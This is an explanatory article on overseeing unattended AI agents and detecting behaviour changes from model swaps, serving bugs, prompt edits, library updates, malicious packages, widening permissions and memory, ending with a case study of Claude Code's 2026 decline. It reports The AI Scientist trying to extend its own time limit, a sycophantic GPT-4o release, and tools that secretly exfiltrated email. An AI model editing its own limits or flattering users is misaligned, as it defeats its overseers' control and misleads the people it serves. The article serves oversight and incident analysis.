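# Human oversight of AI agents that run unattended: detecting changes in their behaviour

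## What is an unattended AI agent, and what determines its behaviour?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model (an AI system that produces text in response to text) chooses actions and other software carries them out. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent given a goal, such as repairing a fault in a program or working through a stack of invoices, opens files, runs commands, queries databases or sends messages until the job ends. The agent is unattended when no person watches or approves each step, for example because the person who started it has gone to a meeting or a timer started it overnight.

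An unattended AI agent has many parts, and different organisations maintain them. When one organisation changes its part, the agent may start to act differently, often even though nobody meant to change the agent. Oversight then depends on a responsible person finding out that the agent's behaviour has changed. How hard that is depends on how the agent works.

### One run, step by step

Nearly all agents share one basic cycle, the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, the coding agent of OpenAI, where he is an engineer. The software around the model, which builds its prompts, runs its tools and decides when it stops, goes by the name of the harness. A run goes like this:

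1. The harness assembles a prompt. In Codex this contains standing instructions, a list of tools with a description of each, a statement of which folders and networks the agent may use, some facts about the computer, and finally the user's request.
2. The harness sends all this to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves the model. The provider's server puts the pieces in order and converts them into tokens, the numbers that stand for fragments of text. The model then generates new tokens one after another.
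3. Those tokens amount either to a final message or to a request for a tool. If the user asked for a diagram in a project's README file, the first request might be for a command that prints the file.
4. The harness runs the command and adds both the request and its result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request in it. The harness treats that message as the end of the turn.

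A final message such as "I added the diagram" is not proof that the task was done well, because the model generated that text and it ends the loop whether or not the diagram is any good. The run's actual results are what the tools did to files, accounts and other systems.

A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. Models accept only a limited amount of text at once, so once the prompt passes a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. Bolin explains that part of this substitute is an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation so far. The person running Codex cannot read this item, so anyone who later inspects the trajectory (the full record of a run, with its inputs, tool calls, results and final output) may be unable to see some of what shaped the later steps.

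### The parts, and who controls them

The loop passes through many things besides the model, though the model gets most of the attention. In the table, "operator" means the person or organisation that puts the agent to work.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns the prompt into the next action | The provider; the operator chooses which model to use |
| Serving software | Arranges the prompt and runs the model on the provider's machines | The provider |
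| Harness | Builds prompts, runs tools, stops the loop | The harness's developer; the operator may choose when to update |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Provider, harness developer and operator, each for a portion |
| Tools | Act on files, databases and other services | Harness developer, operator and outside suppliers |
| Libraries | Supply ready-made code to the harness and tools | Outside maintainers |
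| Permissions | Limit what the tools can reach | The operator, through whatever limits the harness and connected systems enforce |
| Memory | Carries notes or summaries into later steps or runs | The agent writes it; the harness determines what survives |
| Incoming data | Supplies the documents, messages and web pages that the agent reads | Whoever sends or publishes them |

Two terms each cover several items in this list. An agent's configuration is the settings outside its program code that shape it, such as the system prompt, default options, tool list and permissions. A dependency is anything the agent relies on that someone else maintains, such as a library, a tool server or the hosted model.

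Control is more complicated than a table can show. In Codex, according to Bolin, OpenAI's server controls the content of the highest-ranking message, while the harness on the user's machine supplies the tool list and a further set of instructions. Unless the user overrides these instructions, they come from a file that OpenAI writes for each model and ships with the harness. An operator who switches models therefore also switches instructions, perhaps without realising it.

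Many outside tools connect to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and an MCP server can change the list of tools it offers in the middle of a conversation. Codex's restrictions on file and network access apply to the command-line tool that comes with it, but not to MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

The model alone does not determine an agent's behaviour, even when anyone can download the model's files. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs downloadable models through outside providers. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists finding a provider whose serving is stable and correct as a preparatory step, which suggests that the same model can produce different results with different providers. METR also tries out harnesses on a small set of tasks before it measures anything, because a poor choice of harness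 can cause failures that have little to do with the model's ability.

The libraries an agent is built from are the part its operator is least likely to think about. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found 40 previously unknown bugs in three widely used ones, LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. The libraries' developers confirmed 30 of the bugs and fixed 26. Some such bugs are hard to notice because the code finishes without an error and returns a well-formed but wrong answer. The paper adds that the same code can behave very differently under different configurations, so if one operator has had no problems, that is weak evidence that another will have none. A bug in a library does not necessarily affect every agent built on it, since an agent may never call the faulty function.

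### How long agents work alone

Most runs are short. Anthropic found that the median turn in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasts about 45 seconds. The growth has been in the longest turns. The duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These turns come from everyday use, many of them with a user nearby, so they are a poor guide to how long an agent can keep working. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra try to break into a simulated company network. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

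METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. People often confuse this with how long an agent runs, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean 16 hours of running. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, because strong models were succeeding at most of them and results had begun to depend on the analyst's choices. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

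In November 2026, METR published an updated chart with far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is second-hand, so it deserves some caution.

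Agents that can work for a long time can still be unreliable. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once. A researcher running four agents can be at the desk all day and still not watch most of the agents' steps.

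### Three arrangements of oversight

In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each action. The harness pauses before every tool call until the person agrees, so the agent can work only as fast as the person can review. In the second arrangement, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can halt it, but halting it does not undo what it has already done. In the third, someone reads the trajectory or checks the results after the run ends and repairs what can still be repaired.

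After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh divide oversight slightly differently in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They include monitoring during a run and auditing after it, and add "steering", meaning shaping the task, constraints and permissions before the agent starts. They also describe a dilemma for operators, in which the agent loses much of its practical value if people must review every action, but supervision becomes nominal if they see too little. A pause button is useful only to someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it, and human attention is limited.

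Most operators let the agent carry out routine steps on its own and require approval for consequential ones, such as deleting files or spending money. When an agent runs at night under these rules, nearly everything it does is reviewed afterwards, and only a few actions wait for a person to approve them. The agent itself often decides which actions need approval.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

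In this invented example, a company's agent processes 200 supplier invoices every night. A tool extracts the amount from each invoice and passes it to the model, which is instructed to refer any invoice above 5,000 euros to a person and approve the rest. On a typical night, 20 invoices (10%) exceed the limit, and an employee looks at them in the morning.

Then a background update installs a new version of the library that converts numbers written as text into values the computer can compare. Some suppliers write five thousand two hundred euros as "5.200,00", using a point to separate thousands and a comma before the cents, as is usual in much of Europe. The old version of the library handled this correctly. The new one reads the point as a decimal mark and ignores everything from the comma onwards, so it converts the amount to 5.2.

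Six of the night's 20 large invoices use that format. The model receives 5.2, compares it with 5,000 and approves the invoice, which would be correct if the amount were €5.20. The other 14 come from suppliers who write amounts without a thousands separator, as in "5200,00". The library still parses those correctly, and the agent still refers them. Referrals drop from 10% of invoices to 7%.

The purchasing system still pays the full 5,200 euros because it uses its own record of the order, not the agent's figure. If it had paid 5.20 euros, the supplier would have complained within days. Instead, the supplier receives the correct amount, the books balance, and no program reports an error. The company has lost only the human check on six invoices a night, worth more than 30,000 euros together, because its approval step for large sums relied on the number that the library got wrong. An inflated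 or fraudulent invoice among them would now go through unchecked.

### What counts as a behaviour change

An agent run twice on the same task will usually produce two different trajectories, because the model's output involves chance. METR runs each of its tasks six times, partly for this reason. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single trajectory therefore cannot represent the agent's behaviour, which is a distribution of possible trajectories, some more probable than others.

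Let *x* be a task, *τ* a trajectory, and *c* the current state of all the agent's parts. The agent's behaviour is the probability distribution P(*τ* | *x*, *c*) over trajectories. A behaviour change is a lasting shift from P(*τ* | *x*, *c*) to a different distribution P(*τ* | *x*, *c′*) for the same kinds of task, where *c′* is the new state of the parts. Because *c* includes memory, an agent that keeps notes for its next run can change its own behaviour without anyone updating it.

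Holding the tasks fixed matters because a change in them can also change the referral rate. If the company places bigger orders in December and referrals climb to 13%, the agent itself may not have changed since November.

Nobody can write out the whole distribution, so people track some feature of it, such as the share of invoices that the agent refers. For the six misread invoices, the probability of referral falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. For the other 194 it doesn't change, so the share falls from 20/200 to 14/200. The choice of feature determines which changes people can detect. An invoice for "1.250,00" is now also wrongly entered as 1.25, but the agent approves it either way, so the referral share stays the same. Almost any update shifts the distribution a little, if only in the wording of messages, so the operator has to decide which shifts matter.

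A single bad run is not a behaviour change. Suppose the model misjudges a smudged scan and approves an invoice it should have referred, then gets the same invoice right on the next 50 attempts. The company may have lost money, but the agent's distribution of behaviour already included occasional errors like this. A lasting increase in their frequency would be a behaviour change.

Harmful behaviour can also be present from the start. Passi and Singh describe a case involving The AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments exceeded the testers' time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. No update had caused this. Comparing the agent's later runs with its earlier ones would not have revealed the fault, because the earlier runs had it too. Such a comparison would also miss an invoice agent that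 had mishandled dollar invoices since its first night.

A fault that affects one invoice in 10,000 will turn up about once every 50 nights at this company. When it first appears, it will look very much as though something has just changed, even if the fault was there from the start.

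## How can an agent's behaviour change without anyone intending it?

The person who changes one of an agent's parts is usually working on something else, such as a faster server or a tidier prompt, and may not know that the agent exists. Sometimes that person is an attacker who intends harm. In both cases, the operator did not intend the agent's behaviour to change and has to find out that it did.

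Many of the best-documented cases come from chatbots and coding tools, whose users complain in public. An agent that processes invoices at night has no users to complain when its behaviour changes.

### A different model under the same name

An operator normally selects a hosted model by writing its name in the agent's configuration. The provider can then replace the model behind that name without any change to the operator's files.

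On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, with a new version that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

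Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the staff that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so the company had made no special effort to announce it.

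A model's tendency to agree with people affects chatbots like ChatGPT, and it would also affect an agent that reviews colleagues' spending requests. If the model became more agreeable, the agent would approve more requests, and each approval might look reasonable to someone who read only that one.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its ability stays the same. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-4's answers from March and June, and found that the share of its generated code that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10% (recounted in Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, *Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). Critics attributed much of the fall to formatting that the later version added around its code, though many people had taken it as a sign that the model had become worse at programming. A person ignores the marks that set off a block of code, but a program that tries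 to run the whole reply stops at the first mark with a syntax error. The model could therefore write code as well as before and still break software that expected bare code.

Chishti and colleagues saw similar differences when they gave 25 prompts to several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Code for databases and logins stayed stable across models, but the format of structured data varied. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of information that nobody had requested. They report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a hint that the provider had changed something without announcing it. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could explain that failure just as well.

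### Faults in the serving software

A fault in the software that runs a model can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. This software assigns each request to a server, carries out the model's arithmetic and picks each token. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

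The earliest fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming option that let the model take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally raised the share to as much as 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

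An agent is more likely to encounter such a fault than a person who asks one question, because a single run sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a run with 200 requests would have had an 80% chance of at least one bad response. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, its follow-ups probably went there too. That would have concentrated the bad responses in fewer runs, with more in each. Some operators would have seen many bad responses while others saw none, and Anthropic did receive contradictory reports of this kind.

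On 25 August Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault appeared when Anthropic's engineers fixed a different one. To choose the next token, the serving software finds the most probable candidates and picks one of them at random. In December 2024 the engineers discovered that it occasionally dropped the most probable candidate, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which meant that different steps could rank different candidates first. In late August 2025 they fixed this and removed the workaround, since it no longer seemed necessary.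 Removing it exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates.

That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together). The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5. It could never reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

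Users started complaining in early August. Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual ones, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic began deploying a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared.

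The effect on an operator also depended on where it bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% through Google's. Two companies running the same agent on the same model that August could therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether anything had changed.

### Prompts and default settings

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. Like an unattended agent, it publishes its replies without a person approving each one. Faults got into Grok's instructions three times in 2025, each time by a different route.

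In February, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because xAI let users read the prompt. Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

Early on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated matters, such as business software. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompts. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have a team watch Grok's answers around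 the clock. It did not explain how the change had got past review.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to publish antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler, although nobody had directly edited its prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relays the company's explanation that engineers updated code upstream of the bot late on 7 July, and that the new code added a set of old, discarded instructions to the model's input. The language model itself had not changed. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline.

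xAI's staff searched for the responsible lines through experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions. One line told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The other two look harmless. They asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Under an extremist post, however, an instruction to match the tone is an instruction to sound like an extremist. A reviewer who read these lines without such a post in mind could easily have approved them. A rule that employees may not edit the prompt without review might not have applied at all, because the edit was a side effect of a code update.

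Outsiders cannot verify much of this explanation. PolitiFact points out that the July failure came shortly after Musk announced, on 4 July, that xAI had improved Grok, so several changes may have reached the bot within a few days. Only xAI could run the experiments that separate their effects.

Default settings can change an agent's behaviour just as prompts can, but they attract less attention. The mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic at Anthropic came from an option in a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. That option is on by default. When an operator leaves an option unset, the software's maintainer chooses its value and can change it in an update.

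### Libraries, and the libraries behind them

Some library updates cause failures that are easy to notice. *SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests nine programs that run language models on Apple computers. Several depend on MLX, a library for AI calculations on Apple's chips. An update on 21 April 2026 took MLX from version 0.31.1 to 0.31.2, and three of the nine programs broke. One stopped with an error, another would not compile because MLX no longer contained functions it needed, and the third, vllm-mlx, returned no text. The benchmark's maintainers got the first two working again in the same round of tests, but vllm-mlx stayed broken.

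An operator would probably notice the error and the failed compilation within minutes. The empty reply is more dangerous for an agent, because a harness that doesn't check for empty messages could treat it as the final message and end the run with nothing done and no fault reported.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a less obvious failure. Ollama, another of the nine programs, loaded a model file without the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The model still produced text, but in a test of sorting incident reports into categories, the scoring software could not interpret about 92% of its answers. The benchmark's speed tests do not check whether answers are correct, so on their own they could have given Ollama a normal result.

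The silent bugs that Long and colleagues found in agent libraries are even harder to notice. One of their tests checks that a LangChain component can find a particular tool request in a model's reply when the reply also contains other kinds of request. If the component misses that request, the agent can carry on as though the model had never made it. The researchers also cite work in which bugs in such libraries caused applications built on them to carry out tasks incorrectly or mismanage their context. But their search covered existing bugs, so it does not show how often updates introduce new ones.

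The operator may never have chosen the faulty library. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public store of Python libraries. Engineers at FutureSearch (2026) discovered the attack after a plug-in for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, fetched LiteLLM because one of the plug-in's own dependencies required it. According to HeroDevs, a software vendor, the engineers' computer ran out of memory and stopped responding, and they traced the cause to LiteLLM. Willison (2026) reports that Callum McMahon alerted PyPI after confirming the malicious code with help from Claude.

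Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI blocked them about 40 minutes after they appeared at 10:39 UTC, whereas HeroDevs reports about two hours. LiteLLM's figure is more precise and comes from the people who handled the incident, though they had a reason to prefer the shorter one. They believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a program the project used to scan its code for security problems.

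The malicious code in version 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. An agent on an infected computer could therefore have kept choosing the same actions as before, and comparing its trajectories with earlier ones would have revealed nothing. The engineers at FutureSearch noticed the code because it happened to use up their computer's memory.

### Tools that change after approval

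An operator usually approves a tool once, after reading its description or trying it out. If the harness later fetches a newer version, the code that runs is no longer the code the operator approved. The harness also copies the tool's description into the prompt, so a supplier who rewords the description changes the model's instructions, even if the tool works as it did before.

In September 2025 an attacker exploited this kind of trust with a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark's *Security Alert* makes clear that the company had no part in it. Koi, the security firm that found the problem, reports that the attacker copied Postmark's genuine code and published it under the same name in npm, the public store for JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden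 copy of every email to an address outside the user's organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) lists password resets among the exposed messages. Users were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*.

The package's whole record of good behaviour covered about two days, according to a timeline by the security firm Snyk (2025). The first version appeared on 15 September and version 1.0.18 was out by 17 September. Both Postmark and Koi describe an attacker who patiently built up trust over 15 versions, but a high version number is poor evidence that anyone has used a tool for long. The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September, so new users could download the harmful version for about eight days. Removing a package from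 npm does not remove it from computers that already have it.

The model did nothing unusual. It asked the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it. The trajectory of a run with version 1.0.16 could look identical to that of a run with version 1.0.15. To see the difference, someone had to examine the code, as Koi did, or look at the outgoing mail.

### Permissions that widen

Permissions can grow because people add them when an agent gets stuck and then have little reason to remove them. Suppose the invoice agent stops one night because it cannot open an attachment, so an employee gives it access to the shared mailbox. A month later it needs to correct a misspelt supplier name, and she lets it edit the supplier database, which also contains bank account numbers. Each decision solves a real problem, but an agent that could once only approve or refer invoices can now read email from strangers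 and change where payments go, though nobody decided that it should be able to do both.

The model may be no easier to deceive than before. Perhaps it would always have acted on one in a thousand fraudulent emails asking it to change an account number. Before the agent was given the second permission, the attempt would have failed with an error message, but now it succeeds. A test that feeds the agent only ordinary invoices would still pass, because it would not use the new access.

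Security researchers quoted by The Stack complained that users grant "god-mode permissions" to tools they have not audited. The complaint is about how broad the permissions are, and does not establish that the permissions grew step by step.

### Memory and context that accumulate

Suppose the invoice agent keeps notes for its next run. If the employee approves three large invoices in a row from the same supplier, the agent might note that this supplier is reliable. On the fourth night, it might then approve a large invoice without referring it to the employee.

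If the harness drops an instruction when it shortens the history during a long run, the model works without that instruction from then on. InfoQ (2026) describes this kind of pruning, in sessions that had been idle, in its report on the decline in Claude Code's quality in 2026.

When OpenAI investigated the flattering version of GPT-4o, it found some evidence that memory can alter a model's behaviour. In some cases the model's stored memories of a user made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

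*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger numbers, which it labels as projected. They come from 847 simulated workflows, not from working agents. In groups of simulated agents that pass work to each other, the share of tasks completed successfully falls from 87.3% to 50.6% as their behaviour drifts, a relative drop of 42%.

The simulation treats each workflow's first 20 interactions as its baseline and tracks departures from it with a stability index that combines 12 measures, such as how often the agents choose each tool. Detectable drift appears after a median of 73 interactions. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so the very small p-values show only that two groups of simulated workflows differ. The paper also projects that drifted systems need about three times as many human interventions. That comparison is partly circular, because Rath selects the "drifted" group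 by its low stability score, and one of the 12 measures in that score is how often a human has to step in.

Memory can be a hazard, but in this simulation workflows with a separate long-term memory retained 21% more of their stability than those that relied on the conversation history alone. Tests on real agents are needed to find out whether they behave the same way, and Rath's 12 measures could be a starting point for those tests.

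### Changes the agent makes to its own surroundings

An agent that can run commands can also install libraries, edit settings and leave files behind. If these changes persist after the run, the next run starts from a different state. The faulty number library in the invoice example arrived through a background update, but the agent could have installed it itself to open a file it couldn't otherwise open. Every later run would then have misread the same invoices.

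The SiliconBench team deliberately gives an agent this kind of power, within limits. The agent, built on Claude Code, updates the nine programs, runs the benchmark and proposes repairs. When the MLX update broke three of the programs, the agent pinned one to a specific version and fetched the available fixes for the other two. Zhang and colleagues let it edit only the code that connects each program to the benchmark and the settings for each model. It cannot change the test tasks or the scoring, so it cannot repair a failing program by making the test easier. People review its changes before they are used to produce official results. The published examples come from five early runs in April 2026, which is too few to show how well the arrangement works over months.

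Without such limits, an agent might change the conditions that people use to control it. If The AI Scientist had succeeded in extending its own time limit, and the edited file had remained the next day, every later run would have used the longer limit. An operator who checked the list of recent updates would have found nothing to explain the change.

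## Why did it take weeks to find the changes that degraded Claude Code in 2026?

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, attributed the decline to three separate changes.

All three changes were in the harness. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reproduces a post in which Anthropic's developer account said that the model had not become worse and that the API (the interface through which other programs send requests directly to the model) was not affected. The same harness also runs Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that developers use to build their own agents, so a company could have had the problem without using Claude Code. A company that called the same model from its own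 harness would not have noticed it.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

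Anthropic explained the changes about seven weeks after the first one, but no hidden fault lasted that long. The clearing fault lasted 15 days, and the word limits lasted four. The lower effort setting, which Anthropic had chosen on purpose, lasted 34 days.

### The lowered default

The effort setting controls how much reasoning the model generates before it acts. In February, Anthropic set it to high for the new Opus 4.6. The model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen, and users' allowances ran down. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog in the program and in the release notes, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces.

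Anthropic's tests detected a small loss in performance, but the company accepted it because it expected users to prefer the extra speed. This was an error of judgement more than a failure of detection. When users complained, Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. The company then restored high effort and called the change the wrong tradeoff.

The announcement did not reach everyone. In a Hacker News discussion with Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, one user said he had learned of the new default only after output quality collapsed, and had lost perhaps a day of work as a result. A dialog helps even less when an agent starts on a timer, because nobody is there to read it.

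The return to high effort was also slower than the table suggests. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the change of 7 April applied only to Team and Enterprise customers and people who pay through an API key or cloud platform. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it on 22 April, according to claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026), a summary of the release notes. Anthropic says it had resolved all three issues by 20 April, two days earlier.

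### Reasoning that disappeared after an idle hour

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so that later steps can draw on the reasons for earlier edits. On 26 March Anthropic changed what happens to that reasoning when a session has been idle for more than an hour. The fault worked like this:

1. Because Claude Code sends the whole history with every request, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, to avoid processing the same text each time.
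2. If a session stays idle, the servers discard the copy to make room. The next request is then expensive, because they have to process everything again. InfoQ relays an extreme case from Cherny, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of history would spend a significant part of an allowance on one message.
3. Anthropic's engineers wanted Claude Code to make that one request smaller by leaving out old reasoning. After that, it was supposed to send the full history again.
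4. Because of a bug, the instruction stayed in force. Every later request in the session told the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning and discard the rest.
5. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, a new turn began, and even the reasoning behind the work in progress disappeared.

Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier decisions. Suppose it had rejected a simple fix because it would corrupt older files, and had written a longer one instead. Several steps later, the longer fix would still be in the code but the reason for it would be gone, and Claude might replace it with the simple one.

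Because the reasoning was missing, requests also stopped matching the cached copy. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out unexpectedly fast. The bug therefore produced two kinds of complaint, and the one about allowances looked like a billing problem.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of small pieces of the code and of the whole program, automated verification, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The fault appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that starts a new session and finishes within minutes would not trigger it.

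Idle sessions are normal for some people, although Anthropic describes them as a corner case. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open sessions that he had left for an hour or more, and estimated that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. An unattended agent could easily leave a session idle too. If the invoice agent ran on the Agent SDK and waited overnight for an employee's approval, her reply in the morning would resume an idle session.

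Other differences between Anthropic's conditions and the public's made the fault harder to find. Some staff used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. An unrelated internal experiment with message queues also made the problem harder to reproduce. Even tests of the public version mostly missed it, because a separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

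Anthropic later ran its automated review tool on the faulty code again. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This was a single test on a known bug, so it is weak evidence of how many new bugs the tool would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

### A word limit in the system prompt

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no loss in performance on the evaluations it chose.

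During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and they ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line that set a word limit in the release of 20 April. The original evaluations may not have included tasks that the word limit harmed. A 3% drop is also small enough to miss by chance when there are few runs. Anthropic does not say what the evaluation that showed the drop measured or how many tasks it contained.

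Users had little chance of identifying the word limit as a cause, because it arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Anyone disappointed with Opus 4.7 would have blamed the model. The limit also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had written it to correct a tendency of Opus 4.7.

### Why the complaints looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It had also struggled to do this during the serving faults of August 2025. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems.

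The changes affected different people at different times. Someone who set the effort to high by hand and opened a new session for every task would have noticed nothing before 16 April. Someone who kept the default and often returned to old sessions had two problems from 26 March, and restoring high effort on 7 April would have fixed only one. Complaints like these have no common starting date or symptom. Starting a new session also made the clearing fault go away, so a user who did so could easily conclude that the trouble in the first session was bad luck.

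There were many other changes to suspect. The changelog lists 14 releases of Claude Code between 7 and 18 April, several of them with dozens of entries.

The lowered default may also have delayed the search by giving Anthropic a ready explanation for the complaints. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives first attributed the complaints to announced changes meant to reduce delays and token use. Those changes explained why Claude reasoned less, but not why resumed sessions lost their earlier reasoning. Anthropic rejected the accusation that it had not been open with users.

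Outside measurements were no clearer. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, only slightly more than the 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. Some people pointed to falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*. A benchmark that called the model directly through the API could not have detected any of the three changes.

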